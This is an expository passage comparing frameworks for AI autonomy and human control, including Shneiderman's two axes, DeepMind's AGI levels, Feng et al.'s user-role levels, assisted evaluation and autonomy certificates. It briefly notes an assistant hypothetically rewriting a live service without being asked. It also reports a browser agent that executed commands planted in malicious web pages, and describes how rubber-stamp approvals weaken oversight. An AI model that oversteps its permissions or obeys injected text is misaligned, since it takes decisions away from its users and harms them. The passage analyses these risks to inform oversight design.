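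A firm that doubts its classifications may require approval for every action. This is safe only if people keep reading the requests, and research on automation gives good reason to expect that they won't when there are many. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions within well-chosen limits will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one, but this hasn't been tested.

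## Shneiderman's two axes of automation and human control

Permission settings tend to treat automation and human control as opposites, so a firm that lets its assistant do more has to accept less control over it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, traced this assumption to the ten-level scale. He thought designers had learned from the scale to pick a point on a line between human control and automation, and he admitted that he had drawn such a line in his own textbook. He proposed plotting the two on separate axes and aiming for high levels of both.

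He also took full automation to be the goal of the older scales. This is a little unfair, since Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to lower the level of automation if it harmed people's performance. But his complaint about the trade-off fits the upper half of the ten levels, where each step up leaves the person with less control.

### Four quadrants and two danger zones

| | Low automation | High automation |
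|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Phone cameras, lifts, thermostats, dishwashers |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the person frames the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to correct the focus. Shneiderman wants most tasks that are complex and poorly understood to end up in this quadrant. He doesn't want every task there, because an airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves.

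Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives painkillers to hospital patients. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and no patient control. Adding sensors that vary the dose increases automation, but the patient still has no control, and the sensors cannot measure the patient's pain. A trigger gives the patient control with little automation. To prevent overdoses, the device typically blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. In the design he favours, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, software chooses a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

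Shneiderman shades two danger zones at the edges of the chart, one for excessive automation and one for excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed that the software could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. The remedy is to limit their control, for instance with a lock that lets pilots engage reverse thrust only when the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

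The chart doesn't show designers how much automation is too much. Like the Boeing software, an airbag acts without asking anyone, yet Shneiderman approves of it. The airbag differs in that its task is predictable, its makers have proved the design in use, and a person has no time to help, but neither axis measures these differences.

### Four meanings of control

Designs exist in all four quadrants, so automation and human control do not always trade off. But this doesn't show that a designer can automate a particular device further without any loss of control. Replacing the patient's trigger with Shneiderman's favoured design makes doses safer, but the patient no longer decides how large they are. Staff in the control centre gain some control instead. Similarly, his plan for cars in 2040 gives drivers less control and regional traffic centres more. A design can therefore score high on human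 control even though the person using it has lost some.

The answer also depends on what "control" means. Shneiderman's design principles cover several abilities, including expressing and revising intent, acting in small steps, and reversing those steps. Interface designers often support these abilities with separate features. Cohoon (2026), writing about AI agents on a Berkeley Lab blog, discusses settings that constrain the system, stop buttons, and version control for code.

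| The person's ability to | Does more automation reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Set goals | Only if the machine also chooses or changes the goals |
| Steer step by step | Yes, for every step the machine takes by itself |
| Stop the machine | Only if it acts too fast or nobody is watching |
| Undo what it did | Not in itself; it depends mainly on the action |

Shneiderman's claim that high automation can coexist with high human control is easiest to support when control means setting goals. A thermostat runs the heating for months, and the resident still decides how warm the house should be.

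Steering is the hardest kind of control to combine with high automation, because the old trade-off between automation and human control holds here almost by definition. If a repair takes ten steps and the assistant chooses seven, the manager has chosen at most three. She may keep the right to overrule the assistant on any of the seven, but each time she does, that step becomes less automated.

A stop button can work with any amount of automation, as long as someone can press it in time. But people usually watch less closely as automation increases, so they can become less able to stop the machine even though the button is still there.

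Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and how hard the action is to roll back in practice. Reversibility has little to do with who took the action, since an e-mail to customers is equally hard to retract whether the manager or the assistant sent it. More automation can still indirectly make actions harder to undo, because an assistant that makes 50 changes in an hour may build the later ones on an early mistake.

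Automation can therefore increase without reducing people's control over goals, or their ability to stop and undo actions if the designer provides the means. It does reduce their control over steering, because the system chooses more of the steps. Shneiderman's goal of high automation with high human control is attainable if people are willing to give up choosing the steps, as most users of phone cameras are.

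### Where would the sign-up session go?

The chart has no units or scoring rule, so two careful readers could place every episode differently. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as a subject for future research.

| Episode | A plausible placement | Why another reader might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | Medium automation, high control | The manager can't see which causes it left out |
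| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | Medium automation, high control | The assistant wrote most of the text, so automation is high |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | High automation, high control | A yes or no is only a small amount of control |
| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | High automation, low control | She set the goal and can discard the result |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | Low automation, high control | It found the trade-off itself and chose how to word the question |

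Episode D is the most important disagreement, because one reader puts it in the quadrant that Shneiderman recommends and the other puts it with the airbag. The manager set a goal and can undo the work, but she could neither steer nor stop it while she was away. If each ability counts for one point, she has two out of four, which is halfway up the axis. Doubling the weight of undoing moves the episode into the upper half, with three out of five, while doubling the weight of stopping moves it into the lower half, with two out of five. Nothing in the framework favours either weighting. A designer would learn more from the four separate answers, which also distinguish the test copy from a live service where changes are hard to reverse.

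Published sources also disagree about where to place a tool on the two axes. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for working with AI, puts a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control, but Shneiderman describes spell checking as carefully designed to preserve the user's control. His description seems better because a writer can accept or ignore each correction, though the review's placement is defensible if control means the power to change how the checker works.

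### Criticism and later versions

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, argued that the framework relies heavily on supervisory control, which leaves people with monitoring, a task they do badly. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's favourable *Book Review* (2022) also took supervisory control to be central. It summarised the aim of Shneiderman's 2022 book as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. That summary reintroduces the trade-off between automation and control, because it implies that automation beyond some point would reduce human control.

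Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also see an inherent conflict between human control and automation that largely controls itself. They think models like Shneiderman's deal with this conflict only by limiting the automation. The conflict exists for steering, but it doesn't always hold for other kinds of control, since the thermostat controls itself and still serves the resident's goal. They quote Pattie Maes, who debated Shneiderman more than once and said that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it, because she wanted someone else to do it. Maes didn't want to steer, but she would presumably still want to decide whether the car needed fixing and whether to accept the repair.

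Their objection about meaning is harder to answer with a chart. Someone who edits the output of an "autonomous typewriter" may not feel responsible for the text, because editing is a different activity from writing. The manager in Episode B could have all four kinds of control over the query and still not regard it as her work. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* reports that people's sense of ownership and agency differed between experimental conditions, and recommends local editing, version history and reversible choices. The study measured how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had.

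Shneiderman's book has "skeptic's corner" chapters on possible counter-arguments. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* (2022), which cites the book, later refined the idea by advising designers to let people decide how much control to keep over specific tasks, and to automate tasks that computers can do reliably and safely. This partly answers the worry about supervision, because nobody has to watch everything. It also means that a whole assistant has no single position on the chart, just as it has no single level of automation.

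People have since applied Shneiderman's framework to generative AI. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training school teachers, recommends that they get as much as they can from a generative system without ceding authority over it. A teacher can exercise control by adopting the system, limiting its use or refusing it. Refusal is a form of control, but it leaves no automation, so it is a poor example of having both.

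Safin and Balta's chart for AI agents instead plots autonomy against agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect, from text supplied by the user up to final entries in official records. They adapt their autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from agency. Safin and Balta accept the separation but argue that the two are coupled in practice. At higher autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the system stays reliable only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle alone.

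The top right corner of their chart is very different from Shneiderman's because high autonomy on their chart already means little human involvement. It holds an agent that carries out an entire procurement process, writing to official records at every step while a person monitors. They consider this position the most valuable in theory and the hardest to reach in practice. Their closest match to Shneiderman's ideal is probably the "supertool", which can take powerful and often irreversible actions but waits for a person to trigger each one. A firm can also allow more autonomy by restricting the agent to drafts and pending changes, much as the test copy does in Episode D.

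### Heer's shared representations

According to the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, Shneiderman pointed to an article by Jeffrey Heer for examples of high automation with high control. Heer's *Agency plus Automation* (2019) argues for software that enriches people's intellectual work instead of replacing it, with case studies in cleaning data, exploring data through charts, and translation.

Heer uses examples instead of quadrants and is more open than Shneiderman about the drawbacks of control. In his slides *Agency + Automation*, Heer (2018) notes that automated methods can be inaccurate and weaken people's expertise, while people give ambiguous instructions, make biased judgements and struggle with large amounts of data. His remedy is a shared representation, a description of the task that both the person and the software can work on. In DataWrangler, a data-cleaning tool, the user highlights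 part of a table. The software predicts what change the user wants and shows a preview, and the user picks or adjusts it. The result is a script that the user can apply to new data.

This reduces the trade-off over steering, because the software writes the step in a form that the person can inspect and change. The query in Episode B works the same way if the manager can read the query language. If she can't, the assistant could give her a plain description of which visitors the query counts to edit instead.

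The evidence from Heer's tools is encouraging but mixed. DataWrangler's users liked suggestions that followed something they had just done, but often ignored unprompted ones because they preferred to keep the initiative. Voyager recommends charts related to the one a person is viewing. Its users saw over four times as many combinations of variables as users of existing tools, and interacted with more than twice as many. One said the recommendations were so good that "I start thinking less". That user could have ignored every recommendation, so giving people control did not guarantee that they would use it.

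Heer also kept the idea of a continuum. In a later *Agency + Automation* talk, Heer (2021) quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote in 1960 that the decisive problem for machine-assisted translation was to find the "region of optimality" among possible divisions of labour. Designers would have to find that region by experiment, and it could differ between tasks. This goal is testable, though less inspiring than Shneiderman's top right corner, where automation and human control are both high.

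### Autonomy and initiative

DataWrangler's users cared about who acted first, which neither of Shneiderman's axes measures. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, makes initiative a separate axis from autonomy. Autonomy is how independently the AI operates, which Weiss links to the scope of the task it receives. Initiative is how often the AI acts without waiting for a person.

| | Low initiative | High initiative |
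|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Instruction: a person prompts a chatbot, studies the answer and prompts again | Assistance: agents in a text editor comment on claims the writer has just changed |
| High autonomy | Delegation: agents extract data from research papers once a researcher starts them | Co-creation: agents propose themes in a body of text, and a person revises them |

The editor agents are the most useful case. They have a small supporting task and the writer can overrule them, but they start work without being asked. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists this ability as one difference between AI and earlier computing, in which only people initiated actions.

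Other researchers separate automation from human control less sharply than Shneiderman does. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies an agent's autonomy by whether the agent or something outside it takes the initiative. It reports that most agents in such systems become active only when something external triggers them. One exception is an agent that looks for areas where it is uncertain and asks the person about them, much as the assistant does in Episode E.

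In Episode E, the manager decides whether speed or data quality matters more. She would have had the same control over the goal if she had stated her preference in the original request. The difference is in initiative, because the assistant raised the question. This matters because she may not have known about the trade-off, in which case she could hardly have given an instruction about it. In Weiss's example of instruction, by contrast, the user has to tell a chatbot to ask questions before it asks any.

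Initiative also helps separate Episode E from Episode C, in which the assistant stops for approval. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause that always occurs at a fixed step, from an escalation, in which the agent decides to stop. If the firm requires approval for every query, Episode C is a checkpoint, and the assistant shows no initiative by asking. Episode E is an escalation because no rule required the assistant to ask about data quality.

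A high score for initiative doesn't mean the question was worth asking. An assistant that asked the manager to approve every file name would score even higher, and Safin and Balta warn that overly frequent or vague escalations erode trust. Rewriting the live service without being asked would also count as initiative, but it would take a decision away from the manager, whereas the question in Episode E gives her one.

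## Scales built on the roles of user and AI

Delegation and assistance, two of Weiss's combinations of autonomy and initiative, are also familiar working relationships. Two other scales define every level by a working relationship, one using the AI's role (such as tool or collaborator) and the other using the user's role (such as operator or approver).

### Six roles for the AI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The group hoped its levels would give people a common language, as the driving levels had.

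Their main scale grades capability, by performance and by generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

They originally called the Exceptional level "Virtuoso" and renamed it in a later version of the paper, *Position*.

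Generality has two values. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classify the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman Narrow AI. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks.

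A separate scale grades autonomy by the role the AI plays. The third column gives the level of capability at which each role was thought likely to work.

| Level | Who does what | Capability needed | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None | None that are new |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts, for instance with a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skill; disruption of established industries |
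| 2. Consultant | The AI does something substantial, such as summarising documents, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals, as when a chess player trains with a program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread ennui; a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
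| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, in which the AI pursues goals people did not intend; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues' scale describes styles of interaction, whereas they think Sheridan and Verplank's scale and its successors concentrate on how much control a designer gives up to the computer. The newer scale still consists of levels of automation, but it describes them more richly.

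The risks listed for each level are only examples, and they differ in scale. Over-trust can harm a single manager who accepts a wrong explanation from her assistant. Mass job losses depend on how many people use AI and for what, so choosing a lower level for one product does little to prevent them. The level assigned to some risks is also doubtful. Misalignment is listed only at level 5, but an AI that leads a project at level 4 can already do damage if it pursues the wrong goal.

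### What it means to unlock a level

Morris and colleagues say a capability level unlocks a role when people can successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role. They distinguish between levels that make this possible and levels that make it likely. For the consultant role, Competent Narrow AI makes success possible, and Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI makes it likely. Emerging AGI can do this despite its lower level because general systems have uneven abilities. A system that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at the task someone needs.

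People don't have to give AI a role just because it has become capable of filling it. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people might still want to drive to learn how, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. A firm could also give the same AI different levels of autonomy in different circumstances.

Morris and colleagues expect the collaborator, expert and agent roles to work well only if the AI, besides performing well, is good at judging when to ask a person for help and at understanding what people think and feel. Even their fully autonomous agent consults someone when appropriate, so asking a good question helps to qualify an AI for high autonomy on this scale. The assistant in Episode E shows a little of this ability when it asks whether speed or data quality matters more.

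The unlocking levels are predictions that nobody can test precisely yet, because Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or settle which tasks, and how many, a general system must master. The division into narrow and general is also coarser than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality grades, which can accommodate an assistant that is good at most office work and poor at other things.

The prediction for level 5 seems too demanding because it lists only general systems. Morris and colleagues themselves expected that a car able to drive itself everywhere would be a narrow AI. A machine can evidently be autonomous in its own job without being able to do most others.

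### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by what its user still has to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the original request, and can be another AI agent.

| Level | User's role | Controls the user must have | An example from June 2025 |
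|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Can take over work or hand it back, and sees progress in a shared form | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Can give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions, and can set in advance which ones need approval | The coding agent Devin |
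| L5 | Observer | Has an emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

Five versions of one research agent illustrate the levels. All five use the same model and tools and receive the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

At L1 the user decides what to read and when to look for data, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. For example, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can take over if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

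The L3 agent leads the work and asks which literature to explore further. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its output freely. The L4 agent chooses the report's format and asks only for confirmation, whereas the L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. The L5 agent turns the original request into a finished report, and the user can follow its activity logs but cannot redirect it.

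The controls are the most useful part of this scale for a designer, because a team can check whether a product has them. No level requires an undo control, although an L3 user can ask the agent to revise or rerun earlier steps. Two coding agents could therefore both be L4 even if only one saves a copy of the code before changing it.

The levels also combine how much the agent needs the user with how much the user can intervene, although the two can vary separately. An L5 agent neither requires the user's involvement nor permits it. If a developer gave The AI Scientist a pause button and an editor, it would still finish its research without help, but its user could take over at any point. It would behave like an L5 agent but have the controls of an L2 agent. Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high human control therefore doesn't fit any single level.

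The problem already arises at L3. The product manager can open the assistant's test copy and edit the code herself, even if the assistant leads the repair and only consults her. A firm shouldn't have to remove that ability for its assistant to qualify as L3.

### The same words for opposite parties

Both scales have a consultant at one level and a collaborator at another, but the words refer to different parties.

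| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Feng and colleagues: the user is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool | An operator |
| 2 | A consultant | A collaborator |
| 3 | A collaborator | A consultant |
| 4 | An expert | An approver |
| 5 | An agent | An observer |

"Consultant" is more likely than "collaborator" to cause serious confusion. When the AI is the consultant, the person runs the project and asks the AI for help, but when the user is the consultant, the AI runs the project and asks the person for advice. A purchasing policy that allowed "consultant-level AI" could therefore permit nearly opposite arrangements. "Collaborator" causes less trouble because it describes both parties, but its level number differs between the scales.

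The two scales also use "agent" differently. Morris and colleagues use the word only for full autonomy, while Feng and colleagues use it at all five of their levels. At the top level, Morris and colleagues' agent consults a person when appropriate, but Feng and colleagues' L5 agent gives its user no way to reply. A level quoted from either scale is therefore unclear unless the writer names the scale and says whose role it describes.

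### Does autonomy follow from capability?

Feng and colleagues hold capability constant and vary the design, whereas Morris and colleagues start with capability and ask which roles it makes workable. Feng and colleagues present their scale as correcting earlier frameworks, including Morris and colleagues', which they read as suggesting that powerful capabilities make agents effective only at higher levels of autonomy. That reading is not quite fair, because Morris and colleagues explicitly wanted very capable systems to work at low levels of autonomy when the task or setting calls for it.

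Both groups therefore agree that a capable system can have little autonomy, but they differ on whether a weak system can have a lot. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. They call it high in autonomy but low in agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. On Morris and colleagues' scale, such a system could not reach full autonomy.

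Feng and colleagues seem right about simple jobs. A thermostat, for example, can run unsupervised despite having little capability. Morris and colleagues' view is more useful for a general-purpose assistant, because a developer can easily remove every approval step from a weak assistant without improving its work.

Developers have released very autonomous products without waiting for Exceptional AGI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and rates them on the scale of user roles. It puts Perplexity's browser agent Comet at L4 to L5 because Comet works on its own once given a task. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet would execute text from a malicious web page as commands. "Unlocking" is thus a misleading word, since a lack of capability makes a release less likely to go well but doesn't prevent it.

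Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, keep both ideas by using two scales. They work at ExxonMobil, and they object that Feng and colleagues give no method for assessing what an agent can do or what harm a given level might cause. Their own method begins by grading capability from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. This grade is a ceiling on the agent's allowed autonomy:

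| Allowed level | What the agent may do | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one bounded task when called | Hands on |
| A2 | Advise | Instructions on |
| A3 | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its actions, or some other safeguard | Eyes on |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of individual steps | Mind on |
| A5 | Operate under policies that people set in advance | Mind off |

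Reviewers then consider the risk and lower the allowed level if necessary. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues applied the method to two of the company's systems. One repairs gaps in a data platform that handles live readings from drilling sensors. When asked, it finds the gaps, reads the logs to diagnose the cause and starts a repair job. Each of its component agents is only C3, but together they plan and carry out work towards a broader goal, so the whole system is C4. The company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data.

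The other system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on the roughly 20,000 field reports they have to review each year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise (A2). Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record, and installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to reverse.

This is a sensible answer to the dispute, because the company can change the permission without reassessing the system's capability. It also resembles Morris and colleagues' unlocking, with an explicit second step for risk. But a fixed ceiling has the same problem with simple machines. The background calculator would presumably be C1, which limits it to A1, so a person would have to call it each time. The levels are also out of order at the bottom, since an A1 agent may carry out a small task while an A2 agent may only advise. The company's own accounts of two deployments do not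 show that the method leads to better decisions than reviewers would make without it.

Developers who treat autonomy as a design choice also need to know how to build an agent at a given level. Safin and Balta found no systematic account of the architectural techniques that raise or lower an agent's level, either in Feng and colleagues' work or elsewhere.

### Assisted evaluation

If a developer claims that an agent is L3, somebody has to be able to check. Feng and colleagues think that ordinary benchmarks cannot do this, because they record only how many tasks an agent completes, usually alone. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI agent. In outline, it works like this:

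1. The testers choose a set of tasks and a pass threshold, T. They run the agent with no help. If it reaches T on every main task, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, they run it again with a user who gives the kind of help typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting an action. If that isn't enough, the user adds L3 help, such as expertise and preferences, and so on down the scale. The user keeps a log.
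3. Once the agent reaches T on every task, the testers use the log to decide which level best describes the help it received.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks 20 times each, and T is 80 per cent.

| Round | Help available | Writing a query | Repairing a form | Drafting a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | The same, plus advice and preferences | 95% | 85% | 90% |

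The agent first reaches 80 per cent on all three tasks in round 3, so it is L3. An L1 agent would need five rounds, which is expensive. To save money, the testers can start at the level they expect and adjust. If they had guessed L4, they would have started with round 2, seen the agent fail on the form, and moved to round 3, finishing in two rounds instead of three.

Feng and colleagues offer this only as a sketch and leave many decisions to the testers. A user who knows the database well will give better advice than one who doesn't, so the same agent could need less help, or at least less intrusive help, from the first user. More help may also make results worse. Feng and colleagues accept that user involvement could introduce errors into some very complex tasks, and generating options jointly hurt performance in Endsley and Kaber's experiment.

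### Does the evaluation measure design or capability?

The procedure finds the least help with which an agent can succeed. This seems to measure capability, which conflicts with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy as a matter of design. An agent's level can change even if its developers change nothing about when it involves the user. If the testers in the example lowered T to 75 per cent, the agent would pass in round 2 and become L4. At 60 per cent, it would pass in round 1 and become L5.

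A defender could reply that design does affect the result. Suppose two agents have identical abilities, but one must wait for approval before it runs any code. In round 1 nobody is there to approve, so that agent stops and fails, while the other finishes the work. The agent that needs approval passes in round 2 and is rated L4, and the other is rated L5. Feng and colleagues also write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which depends partly on its design.

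This reply works only if the agent cannot continue without an answer. Many assistants could ask the manager whether she prefers speed or data quality, wait a few minutes, and then continue on a reasonable assumption. Such an assistant might pass every task in round 1 and be rated L5, even though its developers designed it to consult her and it does so whenever she is at her desk.

The opposite error is also possible, because an agent with no way to receive help has an L5 design even if it fails in round 1. The testers cannot help it in round 2 without changing the agent, so they must either leave it without a level or rate a different design. An agent that fails with every kind of help also gets no level, although it has a design.

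The objection therefore largely holds, and the procedure measures capability and design together. Testers could separate them fairly easily. They could study design by keeping a user available throughout and recording what the agent asks for, when it waits, and which controls the user has. They could study capability by varying the help the agent gets and recording the pass rates, as in the table. An agent would then have both a level and a success rate at that level, and lowering the threshold would no longer change the level.

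### Autonomy certificates and the single click

Feng and colleagues wanted levels that outsiders could rely on, so they proposed autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in. An independent body would issue it, and they suggested this could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

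The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The independent body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

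Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or debug.

But assisted evaluation is a poor test for this kind of certificate. It measures the least help an agent needs, whereas the certificate is a guarantee that the agent won't exceed a limit. To check an L4 limit, testers should leave a request for approval unanswered and see whether the agent waits. Renewal would also be a burden for general-purpose assistants, because their users often connect new tools. If the manager gave her assistant access to the firm's e-mail system, the assistant might immediately need a new certificate.

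A certified level is also a limited guide to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues give the example of a test, included in some AI companies' safety policies, of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent might pass while an L4 agent fails because it has to stop for approval. The L4 agent would then look safer, even though the two pose similar risks if all it needs is for a user to click "approve".

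Feng and colleagues use this example to argue that safety tests should examine degrees of autonomy. It supports their argument, but it also counts against any rule that infers risk from the level alone. Liu and colleagues assign L1 and L2 to their low-risk tier, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. The agent that needs one click would be medium-risk and the otherwise identical agent that needs none would be high-risk, unless one of the framework's other twelve scores was high enough to put both in the top tier.

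Requiring the user's approval reduces risk if the user reads the requests and sometimes refuses. It gives no protection when the user has bad intentions, and very little when the user approves everything out of habit. Feng and colleagues list habitual approval as an unsolved problem for L4 agents. To assess the risk, an evaluator should therefore test what the agent can do with every approval granted, and separately find out how carefully its users review requests.

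### Five episodes and five roles

Both scales can give every episode of the sign-up session at least a rough code.

| Episode | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | Consultant, level 2 | Operator, L1 |
| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | Consultant or collaborator, level 2 or 3 | Collaborator, L2 |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | Expert, level 4, loosely | Operator or approver, L1 or L4 |
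| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | Expert or agent, level 4 or 5 | Approver or observer, L4 or L5 |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | Collaborator, level 3 | Consultant, L3 |

Episodes B and E, which have no level on the ten-step scale, fit these role-based scales much better. In Feng and colleagues' scale, a collaborator can freely change the agent's work, and a consultant contributes expertise and preferences. In Morris and colleagues' scale, collaborators coordinate goals as well as tasks, which also covers the question in Episode E.

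Episode C is harder to classify on Feng and colleagues' scale, although it suited the older scale best. Approval is a required control at both L1 and L4. The levels differ in who plans the work and how often the agent must ask for approval. The manager is an operator if she plans each step and the assistant needs her consent for everything, and an approver if the assistant runs the investigation and stops only before consequential actions. A coder can't tell which she is from the approval click alone and needs to know about the rest of the session.

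The code for Episode D depends on what the assistant would have done if it had met a serious problem, which it never did. The user, who was absent, counts as an approver if the assistant would have stopped and waited for her, and as an observer if it would have kept trying other solutions until it finished.

On one reasonable coding, the manager plays all five of Feng and colleagues' roles in a single session: operator, collaborator, approver, observer and then consultant. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they documented also operate across a range of levels. Ordinary chat is L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can be anywhere from L3 to L5. They rated ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, at L2 to L4. HubSpot's business agents are L1 to L3 while someone is setting them up, but L5 once a change in the firm's data can start them automatically.

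The team based these ratings on public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not run experiments on the agents, so the ratings may not reflect how the products behave in practice. Staufer and colleagues also warn that users of a chat product may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential actions, because the same interface is used for everything from answering questions to acting on the web. A certificate would show only the highest level. For the manager's assistant this might be L5, which describes her part in Episode D but would mislead her about the other four episodes.

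## Designing for interdependence instead of levels

Every scale so far, including those built on roles, grades an assistant by who does what. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, thought designers had a more pressing question to answer: how to make people and machines get along together. (The first half of the title stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's.)

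### Automation changes the work that remains

Designers who divide a job between a person and a machine assume that the machine can take over its part without changing the rest. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, added that automating a subtask creates new dependencies between the person and the machine, which someone then has to coordinate.

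Episode B of the sign-up session is a small example. If the product manager had written the query herself, she would have had to decide whom to count. With a draft in front of her, she has to notice that it counts staff accounts, which is easy to miss because the query runs and returns a plausible number. She spends less time writing but more time specifying what she wants and checking the result. *Ironies of Generative AI* lists other ways people lose time with these systems, including interruptions, badly reorganised workflows, and a tendency for easy tasks to get easier and hard ones harder.

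De Winter and Dodou reply that such theories are hard to test and give designers broad insight but no explicit answer about whether to automate a function. They also cite Gavan Lintern, who thought that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon function allocation, and Sheridan, who thought that "cooperation" between people and machines still had to be defined in useful terms. These replies seem right, because somebody has to decide whether the assistant may run the query, and *Ironies of Generative AI* itself recommends clear task allocation as a remedy. Dekker and Woods make a good case for also asking how people and machines will work together, but a weaker case for no longer asking which functions to automate.

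### Coactive design

A group led by Matthew Johnson at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) tried to give engineers a way to design for interdependence. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human–machine teams, largely because levels neglect interdependence. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2014) set out a design method based on it.

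Interdependence here means the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in shared work. Some dependencies are hard, so the work can't proceed unless they are met. For example, a railway wagon needs an engine to move, and the engine needs the wagon to carry cargo. Others are soft, so each party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

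Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate also needs a way to control where it leads them. Similarly, once the assistant drafts queries, the manager needs a way to correct them.

The method has three requirements:

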